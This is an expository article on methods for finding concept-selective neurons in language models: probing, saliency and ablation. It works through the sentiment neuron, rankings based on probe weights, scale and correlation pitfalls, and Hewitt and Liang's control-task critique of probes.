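# Finding concept-selective neurons by probing, saliency and ablation, and the control-task critique of probes

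## Neurons, concepts and the three methods

An artificial neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic operations whose settings, called weights, are learned from data. Although no programmer writes a part of a language model to track plural nouns, the model usually puts plural verbs after plural subjects, so something in its arithmetic must depend on grammatical number. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have looked for such dependence in single neurons, the smallest pieces of the network, and have tried to identify which ones stand for plural number, French text or a dog in a picture. Much of this work uses three methods: probing, saliency and ablation. The methods rest on different ideas of what it takes for a neuron to stand for something, and they do not always pick out the same neurons.

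### Neurons, layers and representations

A neuron multiplies each number from the previous stage of the network by a weight, adds up the products and usually passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A layer is a set of neurons that do this at the same stage. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations depend on the input. The list of a layer's activations for one word is a vector, called the layer's representation of the word. In a language model, this representation depends on context, so "bank" is represented differently in "river bank" and "bank loan".

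Papers on language models differ on which of these numbers they call neurons. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which carry information from word to word, and a feed-forward block, which then works on each word separately. The block widens the vector, typically to four times its length, applies the non-linear function and narrows the vector again. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) uses "neuron" only for the dimensions of the widened vector, which is the hidden layer of the feed-forward block. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), a survey of the field, uses it for a single dimension of the output of any component. By the survey's definition, in BERT base, a language model that Google released in 2018, the output vector of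 a layer has 768 neurons, the output of one attention head has 64, and the hidden layer of a feed-forward block has 3,072.

The broader usage is more convenient because experiments in this field cover both kinds. But the difference matters when interpreting a result. The non-linear function acts on each number in the feed-forward hidden layer separately, which is some reason to expect a single number there to mean something by itself. There is much less reason to expect this of a number in the layer's output vector.

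### From concept to neuron, and from neuron to concept

In most of these experiments, a concept is a property that an annotator can mark as present or absent in an input. Sajjad and colleagues define it as a group of words that share a linguistic property, which they admit is a loose definition. In their example sentence "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA", the word "receives" belongs to several such groups because it ends in -s, is a third-person singular verb and opens a verb phrase. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes a wider view, in which humans can interpret only some concepts. A search that starts from human annotations will miss the concepts that humans can't interpret.

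The search can start from a concept or from a neuron. Starting from a concept, a researcher ranks the neurons in some part of the network by how closely each one's activation tracks the concept. One of the simplest scores, Probeless, is a neuron's average activation on words that have the concept minus its average on all other words. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compares Probeless with five other methods.

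A researcher can start from a neuron, collect the inputs that activate it most, and look for what they share. Na, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, did this for convolutional networks, which slide small filters along a text. For each unit, they took the training sentences with the highest average activation and broke them into phrases, words and parts of words. They then repeated each fragment until it filled a sentence of average length, and kept the three fragments that activated the unit most strongly. For unit 108, these were "legal", "law" and "legislative". Sajjad and colleagues object that the repeated-fragment sentences are often ungrammatical, so a unit may be responding to the repetition itself. The objection has some merit, but Na and colleagues also tried ordinary training sentences that contained the fragments,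 and these activated the units more than random sentences did.

Both directions can mislead. A ranking always puts some neuron first, even if no neuron follows the concept closely. Likewise, someone can write a description of any neuron, even a polysemantic one, which responds to several apparently unrelated concepts (perhaps because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, as the superposition hypothesis holds). In 2023 Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 feed-forward neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, and then predict the neurons' activations from the descriptions. According to Feldhus and Kopf, only about 1,000 neurons scored 0.8 or more, where the maximum is 1.

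### Probing, saliency and ablation

*Understanding AI from the Inside* sets a demanding standard for saying that a neuron corresponds to the concept "blue". Its activation must be large at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and manipulating it must shift the model's output towards or away from blue things. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues separate these requirements into two tests. The observational test checks whether a neuron activates on all and only the inputs that refer to the concept, and the intervention test checks whether the neuron has a causal role in how the model handles the concept. Probing is an observational method, while ablation is an intervention. Saliency is closer to ablation, though it does not change the network.

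Probing tests whether one can read the concept from the neuron. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) stresses that it involves two separate rounds of training. The model has already learned its own task and stays frozen. The researcher runs labelled text through it, records the activations and trains a second classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from them. If only one neuron goes in, a simple probe amounts to a threshold, such as classing a word as plural if the activation is above 0.5 and singular if it is below. If many go in, the researcher can rank them by the size of the probe's weights. High accuracy from many neurons is weak evidence of where the information is. Fan and colleagues probed BERT for parts of speech and got an average accuracy of 0.98 from the top 100 neurons in their best-scoring ranking, but 100 random neurons gave 0.92. Fan and colleagues attribute the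 random neurons' success to the probe's capacity to memorise the task, but copies of the same information spread through the network could produce a similar figure.

Saliency measures how sensitive the output is to the neuron. The basic score is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to the activation. If the gradient is 4, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.04. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, note that one backward pass through the network gives all the scores, whereas altering neurons one by one takes a new forward pass each time. Multiplying the gradient by the activation estimates how much the output would fall if the activation went to zero. This estimate is only as accurate as its assumption that the output changes linearly with the activation. A gradient also relates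 a neuron to an output, not to a concept, so Sajjad and colleagues warn that the neuron's meaning stays unknown. Researchers address this by choosing an output that stands for the concept, such as the score of a plural verb or the correct answer to a factual question.

Ablation tests whether the model's behaviour changes without the neuron. The researcher fixes the neuron's activation at some value, runs the model again and compares the results. The value is usually zero, and the main alternative is the neuron's average activation. This choice can affect the result. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that fixing units of image classifiers at their average did more damage than fixing them at zero. To tie the effect to a concept, the researcher needs a behaviour that depends on that concept. For plural number, this could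 be the choice between "is" and "are".

Sajjad and colleagues sort the methods in the literature into five classes: visualisation, corpus-based, probing-based, causation-based and miscellaneous. They compare the methods on seven attributes. A "global" method gathers statistics over many examples, while a "local" one explains a neuron's role in a single example.

| Method | From → to | Scope | Scales to many neurons | Person must interpret | Needs concept labels | Connected with the model's prediction |
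|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visualisation | neuron → concept | local | poorly | yes | no | no |
| Corpus-based, concept search | neuron → concept | global | varies | varies | no | no |
| Corpus-based, neuron search | concept → neurons | global | well | no | yes | no |
| Probing | concept → neurons | global | well | no | yes | no |
| Ablation | concept or output class → neurons | both | moderately | no | no | yes |
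| Attribution (saliency) | concept or output class → neurons | local | well | no | no | yes |

The last column matters most for what follows. Probing finds neurons without using the model's output, whereas ablation and attribution both use it. The survey therefore classes both as causal methods, which is defensible but obscures a difference between them. Ablation measures a change in the output that has actually happened, while attribution uses a gradient to extrapolate from a very small change.

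### Why nobody tests every group

All three methods are easiest to apply to neurons one at a time, but a concept may depend on several neurons together. Sajjad and colleagues regard this as a central open problem. They call trying all combinations "a computationally intractable problem" and cite earlier work for the claim that finding the right group by ablation is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. The 768 neurons in one BERT output vector form 294,528 pairs and about 75 million triples, and the number of possible groups of all sizes is 232 digits long.

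Sharma (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, proved a stronger result with neuroscience in mind. Finding the neurons whose removal abolishes a behaviour, or the smallest set that suffices to produce it, is among the problems that most computer scientists believe are even harder. This holds even for simple on-off neurons with a limited number of connections. Such proofs concern the worst case, and the problem may be easier in a trained network. Still, researchers have to take shortcuts, any of which can miss the group that matters. Some remove one neuron at a time, some extend a promising group step by step, and others cluster neurons that behave alike and ablate the cluster, as *NEAT* (2025) does for concept neurons in large language models.

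### Two meanings of "selectivity"

In this literature, "selectivity" refers to two unrelated quantities, and the survey by Sajjad and colleagues uses the word for both. One is probe selectivity, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) define in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task, in which every word type has a random but fixed label. A low value means the probe may have memorised words.

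Unit selectivity is how much more strongly a neuron responds when a concept is present than when it is absent. Morcos and colleagues take the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, subtract its average over all other classes and divide by the sum of the two. Na and colleagues subtract the unit's average activation without the concept from its average with it, then divide by the range of its activations. A unit that averages 3 on one class and 1 on everything else, with activations from 0 to 10, has a selectivity of 0.5 by the first formula and 0.2 by the second. Figures from different papers are therefore not comparable, even when the papers mean the same thing by "selectivity".

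"Saliency" is also used in more than one sense. In much of the work on language models, a "salient neuron" is any neuron near the top of a ranking, even if the ranking comes from a probe and doesn't use gradients. *ConceptTracer* (2026), a tool for inspecting neurons, has both "saliency" and "selectivity" in its title and scores neurons with measures from information theory.

### An example with two neurons

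Suppose a network has two neurons, h1 and h2, which both equal 1 when the current word is a plural noun and 0 otherwise. The output is the score the network gives to a plural verb. The table compares two ways the output could depend on the neurons. It shows the gradients and ablations at a plural noun, where h1 = h2 = 1 and the output is 4.

| Measurement | Output = 4·h1 | Output = 4·min(1, h1 + h2) |
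|---|---|---|
| Probe on h1 alone | perfect | perfect |
| Probe on h2 alone | perfect | perfect |
| Gradient for h1 | 4 | 0 |
| Gradient for h2 | 0 | 0 |
| Output after ablating h1 | 0 | 4 |
| Output after ablating h2 | 4 | 4 |
| Output after ablating both | 0 | 0 |

When the output is 4·h1, the probe does not distinguish the two neurons, and unit selectivity is 1 for both by either formula. Saliency and ablation single out h1. All of these methods were applied correctly, and they disagree because the information in h2 is encoded, meaning a probe can read it out, but not used, meaning that altering it does not change the output.

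Something like h2 turns up in trained networks too. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a sharper split in two families of language models, where the circuits that encode a concept did not causally overlap with those that generate the output. If that result holds more widely, probes that score well will often identify neurons that have little effect on what the model writes.

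With 4·min(1, h1 + h2), the neurons sum to 2, and the output stops rising at a sum of 1, so both gradients are zero. Ablating one neuron leaves a sum of 1, which still gives the full output. Only ablating both neurons lowers the output, from 4 to 0, and a BERT output vector has 294,528 possible pairs to test. On a singular noun, where both neurons are at zero, the gradient for each is 4.

Shrikumar and colleagues use the same kind of network, without the factor of 4, to show how gradients and single perturbations fail once a signal has saturated. They compare the activations with those for a reference input instead of taking the slope at one point. With a reference of zero for both neurons, their basic rule and integrated gradients both assign each neuron 2 of the 4 points. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path from the reference to the input.

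Ablating neurons to their average can also mislead. If half of the nouns are plural, each neuron averages 0.5. Fixing both at that value gives a sum of 1, which leaves the output on plural nouns at 4 but raises the output on singular nouns from 0 to 4. A researcher who tested only plurals would conclude that neither neuron matters.

Backup of this kind is probably common. Sajjad and colleagues report that a 2020 analysis by Dalvi and colleagues classed 85% of the neurons in pretrained transformers as redundant. They attribute such redundancy partly to dropout, a training technique that switches neurons off at random and so favours networks that spread information across many neurons. If ablating one neuron changes nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that the neuron plays no part.

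## Ranking neurons by the weights of a probe

Researchers can use a probe to measure what a representation contains, and can also rank neurons by the probe's weights to search for concept neurons. An early find was the sentiment neuron, a single unit that tracks whether a product review is favourable. It was also an early case of redundancy, because a probe can classify sentiment almost as well without that neuron.

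### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent language model on more than 82 million Amazon reviews. A recurrent network reads a text piece by piece and carries a vector of activations, called its state, from each piece to the next. This model had a single layer of 4,096 units. It read one byte (roughly a character) at a time and was trained only to predict the next byte. The training data had no labels showing which reviews were favourable.

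Radford and colleagues then trained a probe on the model's state after the last byte of each labelled review. The probe was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability that the review is positive. They added an L1 penalty, which discourages large weights, because it worked better when they had few labelled examples. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the team's post about the work, reports that the probe used "surprisingly few" units, and that one of these was highly predictive by itself. On film reviews from the website IMDB, a threshold on this one unit classified 92.30% correctly, while the full set of 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Radford and colleagues took the small difference to mean that this unit's activation contains almost everything the model retains about sentiment.

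Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit at 1 or −1 at every step while the model generated new reviews. With the unit at 1, the model wrote lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and with the unit at −1, it wrote lines such as "A waste of time and money." The negative reviews sometimes contained favourable sentences. They suggest this may be because the training data had over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. They printed a few samples but did not count how often the sentiment came out as intended or fix other units for comparison. The experiment is good evidence that the unit influences the model's output, but it does not show how much the unit contributes relative to other units.

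Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how well a probe could do without the unit. They used the original model's weights and retrained the logistic regression on three sets of units, for four review datasets. IMDB has full-length film reviews, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and MR have short texts from film reviews, and CR has customer reviews of products.

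| Units given to the probe | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by less than 0.7 points on three collections and raised it slightly on the fourth. On all four, the other 4,095 units together did better than the sentiment neuron alone. The inference from 92.30% and 92.88% was therefore mistaken, because those figures show only that one unit is nearly sufficient for the task, and the other units can still contain the same information.

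Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random groups of 100 units and trained a probe on each. On SST, most of these probes were more accurate than the sentiment neuron, whose accuracy fell in the lower tail of the distribution. The comparison favors the groups because they have 100 times as many units, and 88.52% from a single unit is still impressive. But the result shows how widely the model spreads information about sentiment.

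These results don't contradict the experiment with generated reviews, because Donnelly and Roegiest tested what information the units encode, not what information the language model uses. They removed the sentiment neuron from the probe's input but left it intact in the language model. In a recurrent network, each unit's next activation depends on the whole previous state, so some of the sentiment information in the other units may have come from the sentiment neuron.

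Probing only the state after the last byte has a further weakness. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence lowered the accuracy of the probe on all units from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to guessing. The accuracy of a probe on the average state over the whole sentence stayed at 89.13%. The state after the last byte evidently depends heavily on the last few words, so a neuron's apparent concept can depend on where in the text the researcher records its activation.

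Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own copy of the model and again found one strongly predictive unit, though with the opposite sign, so the concentration in one unit was not an accident of a single training run. Radford and colleagues suggest that this type of network may tend to keep a concept in one unit because it updates each unit of its state separately.

### What the penalty does to the weights

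In a network with this much redundancy, many different sets of weights classify about equally well, and the penalty decides among them. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, made the choice of penalty part of a general method for ranking neurons, which they call linguistic correlation analysis. The probe is a logistic regression on the activation vector zᵢ of each word xᵢ, with a vector of weights θₗ for each label l, such as noun or verb. The probability of label l for word i is exp(θₗ·zᵢ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all labels. Training minimises the loss

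L(θ) = −Σᵢ log P(lᵢ | xᵢ) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

The first term falls as the probe assigns higher probability to the correct labels. The second is the L1 penalty, λ₁ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the third is the L2 penalty, λ₂ times the sum of the squared weights.

L1 and L2 penalties treat redundant neurons differently. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on them. The L1 penalty, the sum of absolute weights, is 2 however the probe divides the total. The L2 penalty, the sum of squares, is 4 if one neuron gets all the weight and 2 if each gets 1, so L2 produces an even split. If one neuron has a slightly wider range, and so needs a little less weight for the same effect, L1 moves all the weight to that neuron.

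L1 and L2 also treat weakly informative neurons differently. Suppose that increasing a neuron's weight lowers the first term at a rate of 0.5 per unit. Under L1 with λ₁ = 1, each unit of weight adds 1 to the penalty, which outweighs the reduction, so the weight stays at exactly zero. Under L2 with λ₂ = 1, the penalty rises at a rate of twice the current weight. This rate starts at zero, so the weight grows until the rate reaches 0.5, at a weight of 0.25. L1 therefore leaves only a few neurons with nonzero weight, whereas L2 gives almost every neuron some weight.

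The elastic net combines the L1 and L2 penalties. The L1 penalty removes weak neurons, and the L2 penalty shares weight among correlated ones. Dalvi and colleagues chose it because they expected a network to contain both single neurons devoted to a property and groups that handle a property together. The probe behind the sentiment neuron had only the L1 penalty, so the small number of units it used reflects the penalty as well as the model. The accuracy of the sentiment neuron alone does not depend on the penalty in this way.

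Researchers still have to choose λ₁ and λ₂. In a test on English parts of speech, the probe of Dalvi and colleagues scored 94.01% with no penalty and 93.40% with both values at 0.00001, which they then used throughout. Raising λ₁ alone to 0.001 reduced accuracy to 82.80%, while the same value for λ₂ alone lowered it by only 0.3 points. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, found choosing the values by hand "cumbersome and error-prone" and automated it. For each pair of values, they take the accuracy with only the top 20% of neurons minus the accuracy with only the bottom 20%, subtract the accuracy lost to the penalties, and keep the pair with the highest result. This search favors penalties that widen the gap between top and bottom neurons, so a large gap in the final results is partly a product of the search.

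### From weights to a ranking

A probe for parts of speech has one set of weights per label, and a neuron may have a large weight for nouns and almost none for verbs. Dalvi and colleagues merge the sets into one ranking as follows:

1. For each label, sort the neurons by absolute weight, largest first.
2. Take neurons from the top of each list until they account for p% of that label's total absolute weight, starting with a very small p.
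3. Add every neuron selected for any label to the ranking, unless it is already there.
4. Increase p and repeat until it reaches 100%.

Suppose neurons A, B, C and D have weights 5, 3, 1 and 1 for nouns, and 1, 1, 6 and 2 for verbs. A and C enter at the first step, B enters once p passes 50%, and D enters once p passes 60%. Each label's strongest neurons therefore rank near the top, even if the label's weights are small overall. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) later called this ranking Linear and compared it with others.

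Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on recurrent language models and on the part of recurrent translation models for English, French and German that reads the source sentence. They checked the rankings in two ways. First they kept the trained probe and set all its inputs to zero except the top or bottom 10%. Then they trained a new probe on only that 10%. The table gives the accuracy for the translation models. "Semantic tags" are labels such as location or month.

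| Task | All neurons | Top 10%, same probe | Bottom 10%, same probe | Top 10%, new probe | Bottom 10%, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French parts of speech | 93.2% | 63.2% | 23.8% | 88.4% | 72.1% |
| English parts of speech | 93.5% | 69.8% | 15.8% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
| German parts of speech | 93.6% | 65.9% | 15.7% | 91.4% | 77.1% |
| English semantic tags | 90.1% | 51.5% | 16.3% | 85.6% | 73.4% |

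The dramatic results with the same probe prove little, because the bottom neurons are the ones to which it gives small weights, so it is bound to fail when it can use only those neurons. The new probes are a fairer test. Their results confirm that the top neurons contain more of the information, but also show that the neurons at the very bottom contain a great deal of it. For English parts of speech, the difference between the top and bottom neurons is less than nine points.

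Dalvi and colleagues also report a baseline that gives another reason for caution about these accuracies. It looks up each word's most frequent tag and ignores the neural network. It scored 91.6% on English parts of speech, against 93.5% for the probe on all neurons of the translation model. In two of their twelve combinations of task and model, the probe did worse than the baseline. A probe could therefore reach most of its score by recognising words, a possibility that Hewitt and Liang designed their control tasks to measure.

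### Closed and open classes

For each label, Dalvi and colleagues counted the top neurons that together hold 25% of the absolute weight. This count may indicate how widely the network spreads the concept. Closed classes, which have a small and fixed set of members, needed only a couple of neurons for names of months and fewer than ten for question adverbs such as "where". Open classes, which readily take in new words and include nouns, verbs and adjectives, needed several dozen.

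The words that most strongly activate a neuron show how specific some neurons are. For neuron 1925 in the English–French model, nine of the top ten words are months and the tenth is "presidential". Neuron 1960 responds to "no", "not", "nothing" and "neither", but also to "appeal". Another neuron has strongly positive activations for third-person present verbs such as "supports" and strongly negative ones for past-tense verbs, so its activation alone separates the two verb forms.

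Durrani and colleagues found a similar pattern in four pretrained language models, where probes needed fewer neurons to identify interjections and the word "to" than plural proper nouns. The pattern seems robust, but the counts may reflect the size of each class's vocabulary more than how the network organises grammar. A probe can identify a month by recognising one of twelve words, so a few neurons that respond to those words are enough. It can't identify all nouns from such a short list.

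### Which neurons the translation model depends on

The ablations so far concerned the probe. To find out which neurons the translation model itself relies on, Dalvi and colleagues built a second ranking that needs no labels. They divided the training data into three parts, trained a separate model on each, and scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model. They expected models trained separately on the same task to all develop the neurons that the task requires.

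They then set neurons to zero in the translation model and measured the change in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a machine translation and a human one. Ablating the top 50 neurons of this ranking, 2.5% of the total, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while ablating the bottom 50 lowered it by about half a point. BLEU fell less when neurons were ranked by their variance or by their distance from the mean, which requires only one model. The top 50 neurons in these rankings had less than 10% overlap with the top 50 of the cross-model ranking.

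In the English–French model, ablating the top neurons in the probe rankings for parts of speech and semantic tags also hurt translation less than ablating the top neurons in the cross-model ranking, though more than ablating that ranking's bottom neurons. The semantic ranking did slightly more damage than the part-of-speech ranking. Dalvi and colleagues expected the probe rankings to do less damage than the cross-model ranking, which is reasonable because a good translation depends on much more than parts of speech, and BLEU scores overall translation quality. The comparison shows that a high place in a concept ranking does not make a neuron important to the model as a whole. It doesn't show whether the model uses the top part-of-speech neurons for parts of speech.

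Dalvi and colleagues mention preliminary experiments in which they could control whether the system translated into the present or the past tense by changing the relevant neurons. The two rankings also partly agree, since both give high ranks to neurons that track a word's position in the sentence.

### Where the top neurons are in BERT and XLNet

Durrani and colleagues applied the probe ranking to BERT, to XLNet (a transformer trained to predict words in shuffled orders) and to two smaller models. Earlier studies had trained a separate probe for each layer, but neighbouring layers often score almost the same, so it is hard to tell where a concept is. Durrani and colleagues instead joined the output vectors of all layers and trained one probe on the result, which forced the probe to divide its weight among the layers. For BERT and XLNet, the joined vector had 9,984 neurons, 768 from each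 of 13 layers, counting the embedding layer at the input.

Durrani and colleagues then added neurons from the top of the ranking, 1% at a time, and trained a new probe each time until its accuracy came within half a percentage point of that of a probe trained on all neurons. For parts of speech, 400 neurons were enough in both models, and the smaller probes had higher probe selectivity than the full ones. Both models needed 1,500 neurons for CCG supertags, which describe how a word combines with its neighbours into a sentence. The ranking also helped much less on this syntactic task. When they set all but 20% of BERT's neurons to zero in a trained probe, keeping the top-ranked neurons gave 75% accuracy and keeping random ones gave 71%, compared with 90% and 28% for parts of speech.

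In most of the models, the top neurons for parts of speech and semantic tags came mainly from the lower layers, and those for supertags from the higher ones. The exception was BERT, where every layer contributed top neurons for parts of speech, the middle layers contributed most for semantic tags, and the final layers contributed most for supertags. In XLNet, most of the top neurons for parts of speech came from the lower layers, but none came from the embedding layer. XLNet's neurons were also more specialised than BERT's, which more often served several labels.

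### Differences in scale

These layer findings depend on comparing weights across neurons whose activations may have very different ranges. Suppose one neuron's activation is 10 for plural nouns and 0 for singular nouns, while another's is 1 for plural and 0 for singular. Both separate the classes perfectly. To raise the probe's score on plural nouns by 4, the first neuron acting alone would need a weight of 0.4 and the second would need a weight of 4, so ranking by weight makes the second look ten times as important.

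When the probe is trained on both neurons with a penalty, the bias reverses and the ranking favors the first neuron. That neuron needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect on the probe's output, so L1 gives it a weight of 0.4 and the second neuron a weight of 0. L2 gives them weights of about 0.40 and about 0.04. Neither ranking reflects a difference in what the neurons encode.

The usual remedy is to normalise each neuron before training the probe, by subtracting its average activation and dividing by its standard deviation. This makes the two neurons in the example identical. Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, found that variance differs a good deal between layers in pretrained models, and repeated the part-of-speech ranking of Durrani and colleagues with and without normalisation. BERT's last layer contributed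 the fewest top neurons without normalisation but was among the largest contributors with it. In XLNet, normalisation took the embedding layer from no top neurons to the largest share, and the first layer after it lost much of its lead.

This preliminary experiment covered only one task, but it undermines the more specific claims about layers. For example, the finding that XLNet's embedding layer holds no important part-of-speech neurons seems to have resulted from differences in scale. Normalised rankings can also mislead. Sajjad, Alam and colleagues point out that a neuron's variance can indicate its importance to the model, and normalisation discards that information. They also suspect that normalisation amplifies noise in layers with very low variance, such as the last two of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Normalising makes more sense for comparing what neurons encode than for finding which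 ones the model relies on.

### Correlated neurons

Normalisation doesn't solve the problem of correlated neurons, because rescaling two neurons leaves the correlation between them unchanged. If a neuron has nine exact copies, L2 regularisation divides the weight among all ten, and each may rank below a less informative neuron that has no copies. L1 regularisation can leave the whole weight on one of the ten and drop the rest, although they are just as informative.

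A neuron can rank high without encoding the concept. Suppose neuron A's activation is a signal for plural number plus unrelated background activity, and neuron B's is the same background activity alone. The best probe subtracts B from A, which leaves only the signal, so the neurons get weights of 1 and −1. They tie for first when ranked by absolute weight, even though a probe on B alone would do no better than guessing.

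Newer work applies the same basic method to large language models. *H-Neurons* (2025) describes a search for neurons associated with hallucination, where a model confidently states something false. The search uses logistic regression with an L1 penalty to select a small set of neurons. On test questions about general knowledge, biomedicine and things that do not exist, probes on the selected neurons beat probes on random ones, often by more than 10 percentage points. Other recent searches fix the number of neurons in advance instead of relying on a penalty.

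*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examines that claim with five checks: correlation with other neurons, stability when the data are resampled, agreement between sparse and dense probes, baselines for interventions, and transfer to other datasets. The selected neurons again detected hallucinations, on both models and across datasets. But in three settings with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with other neurons that the probe could have used. Resampling the data changed part of the selection, and the sparse and dense rankings overlapped little.

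The probe had thus found one set of neurons that predicts hallucination, probably out of many. The comparison with random neurons in *H-Neurons* could not have revealed the other sets, because a selected group can outperform random groups by a wide margin even if the neurons correlated with it would have done just as well.

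## The control-task experiment of Hewitt and Liang

The most-frequent-tag baseline of Dalvi and colleagues was strong, which gives reason to suspect that probes owe much of their accuracy to memorising words. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang of Stanford University measured how well probes can memorise. They kept the usual representations but replaced the real labels with random ones, assigning one to each word in the vocabulary. Some widely used probes learned the random labels almost as well as real parts of speech.

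### How a probe can learn the task by itself

A representation that preserves the whole sentence in some form also preserves everything one could work out from the sentence. Hewitt and Liang point out that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can then learn any task from the representation, whether or not the network ever computed the answer. Hewitt's blog post about the work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, compares the network to a camera. People can train a classifier to name the objects in a camera's pictures, but they don't conclude that the camera has learned to recognise objects.

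To predict labels assigned to single words, a probe needs only the word's identity from the representation. The post illustrates this with an invented language that has three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a network that outputs M for Q words and N for both R and S words. A probe that sees only this output can't tell R from S, and its errors show that the network doesn't distinguish them. If the representation also contains the word's identity, the probe can memorise that the word "a" is an R and the word "b" is an S, so it stops making errors even though the network still treats R and S alike.

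### One random tag for each word type

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. Its layer 0 computes a vector for each word from its spelling alone. Layers 1 and 2 are contextual and process the sentence in both directions. The labelled text came from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of grammatically annotated English. Its standard training set has 39,832 sentences and about 950,000 word tokens. The corpus has 45 part-of-speech tags, such as NN for singular nouns and VBD for past-tense verbs.

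They built the control task as follows:

1. List every word type v in the corpus.
2. For each type, draw one of the 45 tags at random, independently of all other types. Call it C(v).
3. Give every token of that type the label C(v), whatever its context, so that a sentence x₁ … x_T gets the labels C(x₁) … C(x_T).
4. Train a new probe of the same design on these labels and measure its accuracy on sentences that it has not seen.

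The draws follow the distribution of tags in the real data. If 10% of tokens are singular nouns, each word type has a 10% chance of drawing that tag. This makes each label about as common in the control task as in the real one, though Hewitt and Liang note that the exact distribution isn't crucial.

Their two example sentences, "The cat ran quickly ." and "The dog ran after !", contain eight word types. The control labels are numbers from 1 to 45, each standing for a tag.

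| Word type | Real tag in these sentences | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| The | determiner | 10 |
| cat | singular noun | 37 |
| dog | singular noun | 15 |
| ran | past-tense verb | 10 |
| quickly | adverb | 15 |
| after | preposition | 42 |
| . | final punctuation | 3 |
| ! | final punctuation | 42 |

In the real task, "cat" and "dog" have the same tag, so a probe that has learned what nouns look like in the representation can tag both. In the control task, knowing the label for "cat" doesn't help the probe label "dog", and "The" and "ran" share a label despite having nothing grammatical in common. ELMo can't have learned these labels in training, because Hewitt and Liang drew them at random afterwards. They conclude that only the probe can learn the control task, by identifying each word and memorising its label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) later questioned this claim.

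A control task must give every token of a word type the same label. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) uses a simpler check, shuffling the labels across examples. Its probes then had an average accuracy of 0.332 on a three-class task, which is chance. Shuffled labels follow no rule that carries over to new examples, so even a probe with unlimited memory would score at chance on them. This check therefore can't distinguish a probe that memorises words from one that doesn't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* leaves out the requirement for consistent labels when it describes control tasks as random labels on inputs.

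### The ceiling on control accuracy

Even a probe that memorised the label of every word in the training text wouldn't reach 100% on the control task, because some words in the evaluation text never occur in the training text. The ceiling is the share of evaluation tokens whose types occur in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. If 97% of the tokens have types seen in training and guessing succeeds on 10% of the others, the ceiling is 97.3%. Real tags have no such ceiling, since a probe may infer the tag of an unseen word from its spelling or its neighbours.

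Voita and Titov (2020) reran the experiment in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. On ELMo's layer 0, a probe with two hidden layers got 96.3% on the control task but only 93.7% on real part-of-speech tags. The higher control accuracy makes sense because layer 0 ignores context. The word "after" has the same vector in every sentence, so the probe can't distinguish its use as a preposition from its use as an adverb, whereas its control label never changes.

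### The control task for dependency edges

Hewitt and Liang also built a control for a syntactic task. In dependency grammar, each word except the root of the sentence attaches to another word, its head. In "The Ways and Means Committee will hold a hearing on the bill next Tuesday", for example, "hearing" attaches to "hold" and "bill" attaches to "on". The probe predicts the position of each word's head. Each prediction counts separately, so the predicted edges need not form a tree, and the scoring leaves out the root.

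Hewitt and Liang gave each word type one of three behaviours, with equal probability: always attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word. A random position for each word type would not work as a control, because a sentence of eight words has no position 12. In their control version of the example, "Committee" attaches to itself, "Means" to the first word and "hearing" to the full stop at the end. Lowercase "the" attaches to the full stop but capitalised "The" doesn't, so the two evidently count as different types.

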